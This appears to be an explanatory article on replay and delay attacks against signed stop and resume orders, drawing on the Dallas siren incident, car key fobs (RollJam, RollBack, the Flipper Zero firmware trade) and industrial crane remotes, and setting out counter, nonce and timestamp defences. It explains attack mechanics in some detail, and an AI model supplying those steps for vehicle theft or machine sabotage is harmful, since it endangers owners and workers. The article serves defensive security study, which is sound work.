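# Replay attacks on authenticated stop and resume orders, and how receivers check that an order is fresh

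## How a genuine stop order can be recorded and used again

A stop order tells a machine or program to halt, and a resume order tells it to start again. Cranes, trains, satellites and software services receive these orders over radio links and computer networks, where strangers can often listen and sometimes transmit. A careful receiver therefore checks that each order comes from someone entitled to give it, usually by verifying a digital signature, a value that shows who issued the order and that nobody altered it. The signature does not show that the order is current. In a replay attack, someone records a genuine order and sends it again later, unchanged, and a receiver that checks only the signature acts on it a second time. Such a receiver does not check that the order is fresh, meaning that its issuer sent it for the present occasion and the receiver has not already used it.

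Dallas probably suffered a replay attack in 2017. Late on Friday 7 April, all 156 of the city's outdoor storm-warning sirens began to sound, though no tornado was near. According to CBS News' *Dallas Emergency Siren System Hacked*, the sirens sounded about 15 times for 90 seconds each before officials switched off the system at 1:17 a.m., an hour and a half after the first alarm. The 911 lines received about 4,400 calls between 11:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., twice the usual number for a whole night, and some callers waited six minutes.

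In its *City Manager update on outdoor warning siren system* (2017), the City of Dallas did not disclose how the attacker set off its sirens, citing security reasons. The city manager told reporters that the problem was in the radio link, not in software. Radio specialists quoted by Computerworld suggested that someone recorded the activation signal during the monthly test at noon on 5 April and played it back that Friday night. In the same article, an encryption company suggested instead that the attacker found a weak key by trying very many. Both theories come from firms that sell protection against such attacks. Replay is much easier for an attacker, and MITRE's *TID-407*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, lists Dallas as a case of missing replay protection. The entry also describes a flaw in an industrial control protocol from Schneider Electric that could let an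 attacker replay "run" and "stop" commands.

The city repaired the system by adding extra encryption, and by late May the sirens had "constant encrypted communication", according to KFYO's *Security Upgrades Added to Dallas Emergency Siren System*. Whether this prevents another replay depends on details the city did not disclose. Encryption hides a message's content, but an attacker can replay a recording without knowing the content, because the receiver decrypts it to the same order as before. Bastille, a radio security firm, warns of this in *Dallas Siren Attack* (2017). It considers a system much safer if it sends an initialisation vector, a value that changes with each transmission, before every message. This helps only if the receiver rejects values it has seen before.

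### Why a signed order does not go stale

To sign an order, the issuer computes a value from the text of the order and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A message authentication code (MAC) does the same job with a single key that both sides share. In either case the check is a function of three inputs,

valid = V(key, order, signature),

and the time of day is not among them. The same inputs give the same answer next week and next year, until somebody changes the key. If the order consists of the word "stop" and nothing else, one recording of it works for as long as the key does.

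Writing the time into the order gives only limited protection. According to NIST (2009), the US standards agency, a signing time inside a signed message gives no assurance of when it was signed unless the reader can trust the clock it came from. NIST suggests that either a trusted third party add a signed timestamp or the party checking the signature supply data that the signer must include.

The receiver also has to decide how recent a given order must be to count as current. *RFC 9175* (Amsüss, Preuß Mattsson and Selander), an internet standard for small connected devices such as locks and sensors, measures a message's age on the receiver's timescale and leaves the limit to the application. Its two examples are "no more than 42 seconds ago" and "after this server's last reboot". The second needs no clock, which is useful for resume orders.

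### Four acceptance rules

Each of the four common defences adds a signed field to the order and gives the receiver a rule to apply after verifying the signature.

With a nonce, the receiver transmits first. It generates a random number N and sends it to the issuer, who puts the number into the order, signs the whole and sends it back. If n is the number that comes back, the receiver accepts when

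n = N, and N is still unused.

If the receiver issues a new number as a challenge for each order, a recording fails because it carries an older number. This requires a two-way link and a full round trip before the receiver acts. In the version that Amsüss and colleagues describe, a lock refuses the first request to unlock, replies with a challenge, and opens only when the request returns with the challenge inside. They add an age limit, (t1 − t0) < T, where t0 is when the lock generated the challenge and t1 is when the answer arrived. Both times come from the lock's own clock, so the sender's clock doesn't matter.

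The number must also be hard to guess. MITRE's *MID-036* warns against devices that generate it by adding one to a counter each time. An attacker who can predict next week's challenge can pose as the receiver today, collect a genuine signed answer, and keep it until the receiver issues that challenge. Restarts can accidentally cause the same problem. Amsüss and colleagues note that a device without a true source of randomness needs a new random seed after every reboot or must store its state permanently. Otherwise it may repeat earlier numbers, and the old answers will match them.

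A monotonic counter does away with the round trip. The issuer numbers its orders, and the receiver stores L, the highest number it has accepted so far. It accepts an order with number c when

c > L, and then sets L to c.

One-time codes for car keys build on this idea. A counter works over a one-way link and without a clock, but both ends must remember their numbers. If the receiver restarts with L, its stored number, at zero, any order recorded under the current key passes the test. *SecureTime* (2017), a paper on distributing the time securely to many devices, describes a similar gap when a counter reaches its maximum and starts again from zero. If the issuer loses count instead, the receiver rejects genuine orders. For example, if the operator's stop carries the number 1 and the receiver holds 5,000, the machine keeps running. The two sides must then agree on a value again, which is called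 resynchronisation. Amsüss and colleagues do this with a challenge and a reply, so even a counter system may need a two-way link at some point.

Strict counters also reject genuine messages that arrive out of order. *Encryption is Futile* (2018), a paper about attacks on clock synchronisation, describes the usual compromise, in which the receiver accepts any number inside a certain window. Late packets can then get through, but each number still works only once. *Attacks on the Constrained Application Protocol (CoAP)* (2024), a working draft of the internet's standards body by Preuß Mattsson, Fornehed and colleagues, gives the default window as 64 messages in DTLS and 32 in OSCORE, two protocols that protect traffic to small devices.

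A timestamp replaces the number with the time. Let s be the reading of the issuer's clock when it sends the order, and r the reading of the receiver's clock on arrival. The receiver accepts when

|r − s| ≤ W, and the order is not on its list of recent orders.

The receiver needs a list of the orders it has accepted because a recording played back five seconds later still falls inside the acceptance window W. An order stamped s is acceptable from s − W to s + W on the receiver's clock, so the receiver can delete each entry after at most 2W. But a restart empties the list, and to rule out replays the receiver must then refuse all orders for 2W, including genuine emergency stops.

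Microsoft's *Controlling for Clock Skew* explains that the scheme also works only if the sender's and receiver's clocks match to a certain precision. The difference between them, the clock skew, adds directly to the apparent age of every message. Suppose W is 30 seconds. If the receiver's clock runs 40 seconds fast, a stop that the operator has just sent looks 40 seconds old, and the receiver refuses it and every other prompt order. If the clock runs an hour slow, a recording from an hour ago looks new. Preuß Mattsson and colleagues note more generally that a clock that moves backward leads to false acceptance, and one that moves forward leads to false rejection. An attacker who can shift the clock can therefore cause either error.

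The last field is an expiry time E, which the issuer writes into the order. The receiver accepts when

r < E.

An expiry field requires a working clock at the receiver, and the issuer's clock must be accurate enough to set a sensible expiry time E. The field lets the issuer decide how long an order stays valid, whereas with a plain timestamp the receiver decides. It limits replay but doesn't prevent it, because an order that expires at noon works any number of times before then. To prevent replay, the receiver also needs a counter or a list of orders already seen.

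### Why a counter does not stop a delay attack

In a delay attack, the attacker keeps an order from its receiver and delivers it later, so the receiver accepts it for the first time at the wrong moment. Stoll, Pottkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure*, separate the attacks by the number of deliveries: a replayed order arrives more than once, a blocked order never arrives, and a delayed order arrives exactly once, late. A counter that rejects replayed orders can still accept a delayed one, although many writers treat delay as a kind of replay. Suppose the receiver last accepted order 41 and the attacker holds back order 42. L stays at 41, so when order 42 arrives two days later, its number is still greater than L and the receiver accepts it.

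Preuß Mattsson and colleagues, who call freshness "completely different from replay protection", give the example of a door lock. The owner sends "unlock", but an attacker intercepts it, and the owner leaves to call a locksmith. The attacker then delivers the message and the door opens. An acceptance window allows a worse attack. The owner tries again, the second "unlock" works, and later the owner locks the door. The first "unlock" is still unused and inside the window, so the attacker can now open the door with it. A strict counter prevents this second attack, because the "lock" order carries a higher number and the receiver then rejects the older message, but it doesn't prevent the first. If the delayed message is a resume order instead of "unlock", the person who gave up and walked over to look may be inside the machine when it starts.

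*Encryption is Futile* uses a side effect of the strict counter as a partial defence. If ordinary messages flow all the time, each one that gets through makes the older ones unusable, so an attacker who holds back an order to use later must also block every message sent after it. The receiver then receives nothing, and a design that halts on silence (a dead-man's switch) can stop.

Without such a limit, the delay can be long. Stoll and colleagues studied the channel through which German grid operators send power limits to solar inverters, heat pumps and batteries in people's homes. The channel is protected by TLS, the protocol that also secures web traffic. TLS prevents replay within a connection but does not limit how late a message may arrive. In some configurations in use, the only limit is the connection's maximum lifetime of 48 hours, and an attacker can delay an order up to that limit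 without being able to read any orders. Tests on laboratory hardware supported the analysis.

A time check inside the protected message limits the delay. A timestamp limits it to W, and an expiry field limits it to the time left before E. A nonce limits it to T if the receiver sets that age limit; otherwise, an attacker can hold the signed answer for as long as the challenge remains open. None of these checks makes a withheld order arrive. Stoll and colleagues observe that a delay beyond the receiver's limit becomes a blocked message. That is the right outcome for a resume order, but it may not be for a stop order, since a late stop is often better than none.

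### Two states, two orders

When a machine can only be running or stopped, a stop order has no effect if it is already stopped, and a resume order has no effect if it is already running. A replayed stop therefore matters only if someone has resumed the machine since the original order, and a replayed resume only if someone has stopped it again. An order that meant "switch to the other state" would be far worse, because every replay would change the machine's state. If replay was the method used on the Dallas sirens, the same signal could work about 15 times because each activation ended after 90 seconds and the system returned to its resting state.

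Up to this point the two orders mirror each other. The consequences do not:

| | The receiver acts on an old order | The receiver refuses a genuine order |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A needless halt | The machine runs on through an emergency |
| Resume | The machine starts although someone has halted it for a reason | The machine stands idle for longer |

For a stop, false rejection is usually the expensive mistake, and for a resume it is false acceptance. A little arithmetic shows how far this should move the receiver. Let q be the probability that an order is current, given everything the receiver can check, let A be the cost of acting on an old order and R the cost of refusing a genuine one. Accepting costs (1 − q) × A on average, and refusing costs q × R. Accepting is therefore better when

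q > A / (A + R).

If a missed emergency stop is a hundred times as bad as a needless halt, the threshold is 1/101, and the receiver should obey a stop that has only a 1% chance of being current. If wrongly obeying a resume is a hundred times as bad as wrongly ignoring one, the threshold is 100/101, and the receiver should obey only when it is about 99% sure the order is current. These figures are invented, but stops and resumes need different checks whenever the gap between A and R is large.

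The strict check is practical for a resume order because the machine is already halted, and a round trip adds only a second or so of idle time. Amsüss and colleagues also describe a rule that suits resume orders well. Their lock counts its operations and puts the count into the challenge. If e0 is the count at that moment and e1 is the count when the answer arrives, the lock accepts the answer when e1 = e0, meaning that no operation has happened in between. A machine would count stops instead. A resume order that answers stop number 5 is valid only while stop number 5 is the latest. After a sixth stop it fails, whether an attacker recorded it or a slow network delivered it late. The rule also covers the case where one honest operator sends a resume just as another hits stop. A random label for each stop is safer than a running number, which an attacker could predict. If the machine loses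 the label in a restart, it can stay halted and issue a new one.

A stop order should not have to wait for a challenge, which may never get through on a failing link. A signature and a counter are enough in ordinary conditions. If the receiver has lost its memory or cannot trust its clock, halting is the better choice under the threshold above.

If a receiver obeys any correctly signed stop, however old, anyone who records one can replay it to halt the machine each time the operators resume. The formula justifies this leniency only when there is real doubt about whether the order is fresh. If the receiver's memory is intact and shows that this order has already been used, q is close to zero and the receiver should refuse it, even though it is a stop.

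Needless halts can also do harm. Dallas officials ended their false alarm by turning off every siren, so for a time a real storm warning would have had to go out by other means. Stoll and colleagues estimate that an attacker who delayed power limits to several hundred thousand German homes at once could push the grid's frequency far enough off its normal value that operators might have to cut off customers. The attacker would need specific knowledge of each type of installation, and they are uncertain how far that knowledge carries over from one type to another. A power limit is a kind of partial stop order. It does little harm at one house, but the harm it does at the wrong moment depends on how many other houses receive one at the same time.

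## Car key fobs: one-time codes built on a counter

A car key fob is a remote that locks and unlocks a car's doors. Locking resembles a stop order because it puts the car into its safe state, and unlocking resembles a resume order. Early remotes sent the same code at every press. In *RollBack*, Csikor, Lim and colleagues (2022) trace this weakness to the motorised garage doors of the 1970s, which anyone could open by recording the code and playing it back. The industry responded with the rolling code, a one-time code the fob derives from a counter that only increases.

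### How the car decides which codes to accept

The best-documented system is KeeLoq, from the chip-maker Microchip. *HCS512 KEELOQ Code Hopping Decoder* (2011) is the datasheet for one of its receiver chips. The fob holds a secret key and a 16-bit counter, which can take 65,536 values. Each press adds one to the counter, and the fob encrypts the new number with its key and transmits it. Adding one to the counter changes more than half of the encrypted bits, so someone who has recorded one code cannot work out the next without the key.

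The car holds the same key. It decrypts the code, checks that the result belongs to a fob it knows, and reads off the number c. It then compares c with L, the last number it accepted from that fob:

d = (c − L) mod 65,536

Here d is the fob's lead over the car, and "mod" means that the count starts again from zero after 65,535. There are three possible results:

- If d is at least 1 and under 16, the car carries out the order at once and sets L to c.
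- If d is larger, up to 2^15 (32,768), the car does nothing yet but remembers c. If the next code carries c + 1, the car carries out that order and sets L to c + 1.
- If d is anything else, the car ignores the code.

A replayed code gives the third result. If L is 100 and someone plays back number 99, d is 65,535, far outside both acceptance windows.

The two windows are meant to prevent false rejection. Each press out of the car's range advances the fob's counter but not L. Csikor and colleagues give the examples of a fob in a pocket and a toddler playing with the keys. If the car accepted only the next number, one such press would lock the owner out. With the windows, ten stray presses make no difference, and after forty the owner has to press twice. Microchip expects people to do this anyway, because it is "human nature" to press again when nothing happens. Manufacturers choose the window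 sizes, and Csikor and colleagues note that their thresholds differ.

The third range blocks a used code only temporarily, because the range moves forward with L. After 32,768 further presses, an old code is back in the second range, where two consecutive recordings are enough. At ten presses a day this takes about nine years, so it hardly matters for a car. It would matter for a dead-man's switch that sends permission to run ten times a second, which would use up 32,768 numbers in 55 minutes. Such a switch needs a longer counter or frequent key changes.

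### RollJam: a code the car never received

In 2015 the security researcher Samy Kamkar demonstrated RollJam, a device that carries out a delay attack on a car. Suppose L is 100 and the owner presses "unlock". The fob sends number 101, but the device records it and blocks the car's reception. The owner presses again. The device records and blocks 102 as well, and at the same moment transmits 101. The doors open, and the owner assumes the first press didn't register. L is now 101, so the car would still accept the 102 that the attacker has recorded.

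The counter works as designed throughout. According to Gizmodo, Kamkar's device worked on cars from Ford, Toyota, Volkswagen, Chrysler, Nissan and Lotus, and on add-on alarms from Cobra and Viper. Newer Cadillacs resisted it because their codes expired after a short time.

Csikor and colleagues point out that the stolen code works only once and becomes useless as soon as the owner presses any button without the device in the way. The attacker therefore has to keep the device near the car and repeat the exchange at every press.

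Thieves also use a simpler method, blocking the "lock" order as the owner walks away. The car stays unlocked, and no freshness check can help because the car never receives the order. The owner's only protection is to notice that the lights did not flash.

### RollBack: old codes that turn the counter back

RollBack is worse, because it makes the car accept codes that it has already used. Csikor and colleagues found that many cars do so if the codes arrive in the order the fob first sent them. Suppose an attacker recorded codes 500 and 501 in the spring, and by autumn L has reached 900. Both are in the blocked range, so the car should ignore them. A vulnerable car that receives the two in sequence sets L to 501 and unlocks its doors. Any codes the attacker recorded from 502 up are now ahead of L and work again. If one of them is a "lock" code, the attacker can lock the car afterwards and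 leave no sign of the entry.

The owner's fob keeps working because its counter is now 400 ahead of the car's. Under Microchip's published rule the owner would need one extra press, although Csikor and colleagues report that victims notice no difference. The owner's next accepted code raises L past 900, and the attacker can lower it again by replaying the same two recordings. Unlike RollJam, the attack needs no jamming, so the car can receive the original codes normally while the attacker records them, and the owner has nothing to notice.

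In Singapore, Csikor and colleagues tested their own cars and those of friends and relatives. Of the 21 vehicles in their table, 14 were vulnerable, which the paper gives as about 70%. Five of these cars opened after two recorded codes, five needed three, and four needed five. On two cars the replayed codes had to follow each other within seconds, while the other twelve had no time limit. Three cars did not require strictly consecutive codes, so the owner could have used the fob between the two recordings. Two signals that the researchers kept for about 100 days still worked.

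A sample of friends' cars is weak evidence about cars worldwide, and later figures are lower. The journal version of *RollBack* (Csikor, Lim and colleagues, 2023), which included data contributed by other people, found that about 50% of the vehicles examined in Asia were vulnerable and that the effect was smaller in Europe and North America. Gomez (2023) reported three more affected cars, the newest from 2022, in *Upgrading Rollback Agnostic Replay Attacks*, a conference talk for the security firm IOActive, but did not name them. In July 2022, about a month before Csikor and colleagues first presented RollBack, two other researchers announced Rolling-PWN, a similar weakness in Hondas built between 2012 and 2022, without disclosing how many codes the attack takes. All four Hondas in the RollBack table were vulnerable.

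Car-sharing companies are particularly vulnerable because they leave the genuine fob inside the car for the customer. A customer can record a few presses during a rental, then replay them weeks later to open the car and steal someone else's belongings. Csikor and colleagues suggest that the company's app should switch off the fob receiver between rentals. A factory would face the same problem with a contractor who had used a machine's remote control for a day.

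### Lock codes that revive unlock codes

Cars vulnerable to RollBack keep one counter for all the buttons on a fob, so the old codes can come from any mix of buttons. Replaying an old "lock" and then an old "unlock" turns the counter back just as two "unlocks" would, and the car then carries out the last order. This makes recording easier, since people often press "lock" twice to see the lights flash. On a machine with the same flaw, recordings of harmless stop orders could help an attacker get an old resume order accepted.

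Csikor and colleagues propose a separate counter for each button, so that old "lock" codes could turn back only the "lock" counter. But this would probably make RollJam easier. With a shared counter, the owner's next "lock" order invalidates a held-back "unlock" code. With separate counters, the stolen code would stay valid until the owner next unlocks the car, and the attacker would no longer have to keep a device nearby. A shared counter is better for stop and resume orders, provided that nothing can turn it back.

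### Why the cars accept old codes

Csikor and colleagues could not establish the root cause of the weakness. In March 2022 they met NXP, which makes chips used in many of the fobs, and concluded that the weakness was real and lay in the car's receiver. Other companies build the receivers, and few of them publish how their receivers work.

Their best candidate explanation is the procedure by which a car learns a new fob. In Microchip's version, someone puts the receiver into learning mode and then presses the new fob's button twice. If the two codes are sequential, the receiver stores the fob's key and current number. Csikor and colleagues found no step that compares this number with an earlier L, which makes sense because a new fob's counter cannot match anything yet. A car that never left learning mode, or didn't require it, would treat two consecutive old codes as coming from a new fob.

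Several facts do not fit this explanation. Nobody had put the test cars into learning mode. Microchip's procedure takes two codes, but some cars needed three or five, and others accepted codes that were not consecutive. Microchip's description also does not specify whether the receiver carries out the second order, but all the vulnerable cars did. These differences do not rule the explanation out, because Microchip calls its synchronisation method only a typical implementation, which makers can alter in their own software.

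Any recovery feature of this kind has the same problem. A fob may lose its count when the owner changes the battery, and it then sends valid codes with numbers that are too low. A recording consists of the same kind of codes, so the car cannot tell the two apart by their numbers, however many it receives. A car that accepts codes from the reset fob will therefore also accept the recording.

### The 2025 firmware trade

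*Inside the Underground Trade of ‘Flipper Zero’ Tech to Break into Cars*, published by 404 Media in August 2025, described hackers who sell software for opening cars with the Flipper Zero, a $199 handheld radio tool. One seller charged $600 or $1,000 and claimed about 150 customers in two years. The seller listed nearly 200 car models, many of them from 2025. Jacobs (2025) concluded in *This $199 Hacking Device Will Probably Let Thieves Steal Your Car* that the software can unlock a car but not start it. Hyundai told 404 Media that it knew of no confirmed thefts of its cars by this method.

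Accounts differ on how the software works. According to 404 Media, it intercepts one code and calculates the next. *Flipper Zero DarkWeb Firmware Bypasses Rolling Code Security*, a post on a site for radio hobbyists, gives two possible explanations: the sellers know the code sequence from leaks or earlier guessing, or the software performs RollBack. Flipper, the company that makes the device, says that the sellers are reusing old leaked manufacturer keys and weaknesses documented in 2006, and that carmakers have since moved to two-way authentication. Both the sellers and Flipper have a stake in whether the method seems new and powerful.

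The reported effects point to a copied key. Demonstrations show that a single captured press is enough to imitate every button on the fob. RollBack needed at least two codes on every vulnerable car in the 2022 table, and it can only replay orders that the attacker recorded. The owner's fob also behaves differently afterwards:

| | What the attacker holds | The car's counter | The owner's fob |
|---|---|---|---|
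| RollJam | One genuine code that the car never received | Moves forward as usual | Keeps working |
| RollBack | Two to five used codes | Moves back | Keeps working |
| Copied key | The means to make any future code | Moves ahead of the fob | Falls out of step |

The last row matches 404 Media's report that the genuine fob can stop working until someone resets it. Suppose the fob and the car are both at 900, and the copy sends 901 to 905. The owner's next five presses repeat those numbers, so the car ignores them, but the sixth would work. If the fob stops working until a reset, the copy has probably jumped much further ahead, which the second acceptance window allows. An attacker who did this to a machine's remote control would disable the operator's stop button, and the operator might not find out until an emergency.

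A single leak can expose the keys for a whole range of cars. In KeeLoq, a fob's key usually depends on its serial number and a manufacturer's code, and Microchip says this code is typically the same in all of a system's receivers. Flipper describes the same risk for carmakers that used one key across a model line.

Some cars do not use rolling codes. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6030* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, describes a keyless entry system with one fixed code for locking and another for unlocking. Researchers confirmed the replay attack on a 2024 Kia Soluto and other Kia models in Ecuador, and the flaw's listed severity is 9.4 out of 10. Checking that an order is fresh also does not protect a car without authentication. In *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*, Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found pairing or authentication flaws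 in three of six app-based systems, which could let strangers unlock or immobilise an estimated two million or more vehicles.

### What better checks would cost

A timestamp inside the encrypted code would stop RollBack and shorten the life of a code stolen with RollJam. Microchip already sells such a system, listed in its *KeeLoq Technology* as Ultimate KeeLoq, which uses a timer as well as a counter. At each press the fob sends its timer reading, and the car compares it with its own timer, which runs at the same rate. Microchip's *Ultimate KeeLoq Technology* explains that the car has to store the timer value from when the fob and car last synchronised, the last timestamp it received and a resynchronisation counter. In 2022 Csikor and colleagues could not confirm that any maker of car entry systems had adopted Ultimate KeeLoq.

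The difficulty is clock skew. Electronics For You's *Implementing High Security Remote Control Systems* gives typical tolerances for the quartz crystals that drive cheap timers: 5 to 40 parts per million from the factory, and up to 20 more from temperature. In the worst case, with the fob and the car each off by 60 parts per million in opposite directions, their clocks drift apart by about 10 seconds a day. At that rate, a fixed window of 30 seconds would lock out an owner after three days away. After a month the gap would be about five minutes, and a window that wide would let an attacker hold back a code for several minutes before using it. A sensible receiver corrects its estimate of the fob's clock at every accepted press and widens the window only as days pass without one.

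A timer must also keep running. When the fob's battery runs out, the owner has to resynchronise it by hand. If the receiver loses power, someone may have to pair every fob again, so Electronics For You recommends a backup clock with its own battery. The article, which describes a technique that Microchip has patented, calls replay and jamming "basically useless" against it. This claim is too strong for jamming, because an attacker can still block a "lock" order and leave the car unlocked.

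Having the car send a challenge avoids the clock problem, but the fob then needs a receiver and the car needs a transmitter. Ordinary button fobs only transmit, which keeps them small and lets a battery last up to four years. *A Secure Communication Protocol for Remote Keyless Entry System* (2025) proposes an exchange with fresh random values and a new key in every round, so that a recorded command no longer decrypts to anything the car accepts. If only one side changes its key, the keys no longer match, so such a scheme also needs a careful recovery rule.

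Hands-free systems, which open the car when the owner pulls the door handle, already use a challenge and a response. Thieves get around this with a relay attack, passing the car's challenge to a fob inside the owner's house and passing the response back. The response is genuine and fresh, but the fob is not beside the car. Flipper says this is how thieves actually steal cars today.

Carmakers have had little reason to pay for any of this in a simple fob. Csikor and colleagues think manufacturers may see little difference between a RollBack attack and breaking a window, since the attacker must target one car at a time and cannot drive it away. Repairs are also expensive, because a car that cannot update its receiver over the air has to go back to a dealer.

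### Recovery for a stop button

A machine's receiver should apply different rules to stop and resume orders. If a remote stop button used the car's acceptance windows, forty accidental presses in a pocket would make the receiver ignore the first real emergency press. Since missing a stop is usually the more harmful mistake, the receiver should obey a stop with any positive lead at the first press and use the two-press rule only for resume orders.

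A transmitter whose count has fallen behind is harder to deal with, because its stop orders look like replays and a strict receiver ignores them. If transmitters in that workplace sometimes lose their count, a low-numbered stop has a fair chance of being genuine, so the receiver can halt the machine but, unlike the vulnerable cars, leave L unchanged. An attacker who replays an old stop can then only cause a halt. If the receiver also lowered L, the same recording could make old resume orders valid again.

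Lowering L is never a safe way to recover, because a run of old codes, however long, shows only that someone was once within range of a genuine transmitter. Recovery requires evidence that a recording can't contain, such as the answer to a new challenge or the action of a person standing at the machine. That person can also install a new key and restart the count from zero, because every order recorded under the old key will then fail authentication.

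## Crane remote controls: stop and start signals that can be recorded

Many crane operators work from the ground with a handheld remote. A receiver on the crane responds to each button press by switching relays that power the motors. Hoists, drills and mining machines use the same kind of remote, and most of these remotes have a start button and an emergency stop. In 2019 researchers at the security company Trend Micro reported that orders sent by these remotes had less protection against replay than the "unlock" button of a car.

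The project grew out of a building renovation in 2016. In *Radio Killed the Radio Stars*, one of the researchers recalls seeing bursts of radio signals that matched the movements of a crane overhead. The researcher asked a worker what would happen if someone lowered a load onto a person, and the worker answered that anyone who did that must have serious problems. That answer is reassuring only if nobody but the operator can send the order.

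### Seven vendors and five attacks

For *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications* (2019), Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues read the documentation of 17 vendors and tested 14 devices from seven of them. They bought remotes from two vendors, Saga and Juuko, and tested them in the laboratory with a toy crane in place of a real one. They tested the other five vendors' devices on machines in use at construction sites, factories and transport companies. They found more than a dozen construction sites with such remotes within a radius of 10 km, and eight allowed tests.

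They tried five kinds of attack:

- **Replay.** This worked on all seven vendors' devices.
- **Command injection.** The attacker turns one recorded order into another, for example "down" into "up". The researchers tried this only on Saga and Juuko, and it worked on both.
- **Emergency-stop abuse.** The attacker sends the emergency stop over and over. It worked on six vendors' devices, and the seventh vendor's device has no emergency stop.
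- **Malicious re-pairing.** The attacker makes the receiver adopt a new remote in place of the operator's. It worked on Saga and Juuko once the researchers had switched on the pairing function.
- **Malicious reprogramming.** The attacker changes the remote's software through an infected computer. Saga and Juuko had no protection against this, and Telecrane's manual showed none.

Pairing a new remote can leave the operator without a working stop button, because the receiver then ignores the original remote. If the owner had enabled pairing, one vendor's receiver accepted new remotes for four minutes after every power-up, without anyone having to touch the machine. Andersson and colleagues find this somewhat understandable, since the receiver is often at the top of a crane. But this design doesn't check that someone is physically at the receiver, which an attacker cannot fake by radio.

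### Why the receivers accepted recordings

Each order carried a pairing code, a fixed number that identifies the remote to the receiver. It lets several remotes work side by side without interfering, and some makers print it on the case. The receiver compared this code with the one in its memory and checked nothing that changed from one press to the next, so a recorded order stayed valid until someone changed the pairing. Car makers had dealt with this problem by using rolling codes, but according to Trend Micro's *Attacks Against Industrial Radio Remote Controllers*, none of the industrial products used them.

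Juuko's messages contained a changing value that Andersson and colleagues believe was the start of a rolling code, but the receiver ignored it. In the notation of the first section, the remote sent c, but the receiver never tested whether c > L. Juuko's remotes also send heartbeats, short messages at regular intervals that show the remote is in range. Numbering the heartbeats would have kept the remote's and receiver's counters matched without the operator having to resynchronise them, and the researchers were surprised that Juuko did not use them for this.

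A counter alone would not have been enough. The messages had weak encryption or none, so an attacker who could forge an order could also write the next number into it. A MAC or a signature has to protect the number, and some of the installed hardware may be too limited to compute one. The designs date from decades ago, when radio attacks were expensive and the makers worried about interference and malfunction.

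### A stop order without end

The emergency stop opens two safety relays between the power supply and the relays that move the machine. While the safety relays are open, no other button has any effect.

In the two-state model, a replayed stop has no effect on a machine that is already stopped, so the operator needs only one restart to recover from a single replay. If the attacker repeats the stop every t seconds, the machine runs for at most t seconds after each restart. Andersson and colleagues tested this by rapidly sending "start" from the genuine remote during the attack. The relays closed at each start and opened again immediately. A stop takes priority over a start for safety reasons, so the operator cannot keep the machine running by pressing start faster.

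A counter would block the replay, because the receiver could reject a number that had already been used and still act on the operator's next press of the emergency stop. The receivers in the study kept no count, so they treated every copy as a new emergency stop.

The researchers suggest that someone could stop a crane repeatedly to sabotage a site, or to imitate a fault and demand money. They present these as scenarios, and CyberScoop's *Look to the sky* reported in January 2019 that nobody had seen such attacks in the wild. The lack of sightings is weak evidence of safety, because a replayed order looks exactly like a genuine one and these machines normally keep no log. A crew whose crane keeps stopping would probably replace the remote without suspecting an attack.

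### A start after the emergency stop

More dangerously, Andersson and colleagues could in every case switch the machine on after its operator had pressed the emergency stop. The operator may have pressed it because somebody was under the load, yet replaying a single recorded "start" signal is enough to undo the stop. Recorded movement orders then work as well.

Some remotes require a passcode or a physical key before they will send a start order. This does not prevent replay, because the remote checks the passcode and then transmits an ordinary start order, which anyone in range can record. The researchers received such signals from up to 300 metres away.

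An emergency stop button wired into a machine normally stays pressed and holds the circuit open until somebody releases it. A radio receiver responds only to the orders that reach it, so a later "start" can cancel the stop even if the button is still pressed.

A strict counter shared by all buttons closes most of this gap, because the operator's stop raises L, the last number the receiver accepted, above the number of every earlier start. An attacker can still delay a start that the operator sent after the stop and deliver it later. Numbered heartbeats would make this harder, because the first one to arrive raises L past the delayed start's number. Ruling it out would require tying each start to a particular stop, which needs a two-way link.

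### Halting when the signal disappears

Radio messages often get lost, so an emergency stop should not depend on a single message. A remote can send the stop many times. If interference destroys each copy with a probability of one half, independently of the others, ten copies all fail only about once in a thousand presses. But jamming, which is deliberate interference, destroys all the copies together.

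The stronger measure is a dead-man's switch, which halts the machine when the heartbeats stop arriving. Someone who blocks the operator's stop order also blocks the heartbeats, so the machine still halts. Neither measure requires cryptography if noise is the only threat.

The heartbeats need the same freshness check as a resume order, because each one allows the machine to keep running. Andersson and colleagues forged Juuko's heartbeats, and the receiver responded as if a remote were in range when none was. An attacker who could do this while blocking the real remote might keep a machine running through an emergency stop, and the dead-man's switch would not trip.

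If a machine halts when its radio link goes silent, anyone who can jam the link can halt the machine. *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain* (2022), which analyzes a radio standard for factory sensors and actuators, describes a related attack in which replayed messages keep the base unit too busy to process valid ones in time, so it falls back to its safe state. The paper rates this as harmful to availability but not to safety, and considers flooding, jamming and replay easier than the attacks that do threaten safety. Some of the crane remotes sent continuous heartbeats to keep their channel occupied as a defense, but a slightly stronger or closer transmitter overcame this.

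Better cryptography would therefore prevent an attacker from replaying emergency stops, but not from halting the crane by other means. It would protect the start order, where a mistake can kill someone.

### Which vendors repaired their remotes

The disclosures led to ten advisories and three alerts from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, whose work later moved under the cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA's *Hetronic Nova-M* and ICS-CERT's *Telecrane F25 Series* describe the same flaw in the same words. Both products use fixed codes that an attacker can record and retransmit, which could leave a load in a permanent "stop" state. Both advisories rate the flaw's severity at 7.6 out of 10 and the skill needed to exploit it as low. CISA's *GAIN Electronic Co. Ltd SAGA1-L Series* rates the severity of Saga's replay flaw at 8.3.

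| Vendor | Where the researchers tested | Stop repeated in a loop | Response to the replay flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saga | Laboratory | Worked | New firmware |
| Juuko | Laboratory | Worked | New firmware |
| Hetronic | Real sites | Worked | Free firmware for remotes and receivers |
| Telecrane | Real site | Worked | New firmware |
| Autec | Real sites | Worked | No fix, support had ended |
| Elca | Real site | Worked | No fix, support had ended |
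| Circuit Design | Real site | No emergency stop | No fix, product "designed to specification" |

Juuko was slow to fix the flaw. According to the Zero Day Initiative (2022), Trend Micro's programme for reporting flaws, ICS-CERT received the report in July 2018 and by November had gone months without a reply from the vendor. The programme then announced that it would publish the flaw without a fix. CISA's *SHUN HU Technology JUUKO Industrial Radio Remote Control* later listed new firmware. Stephen Hilt, one of the researchers, told CyberScoop that many vendors had never thought about security and that the team had to explain how a replay works.

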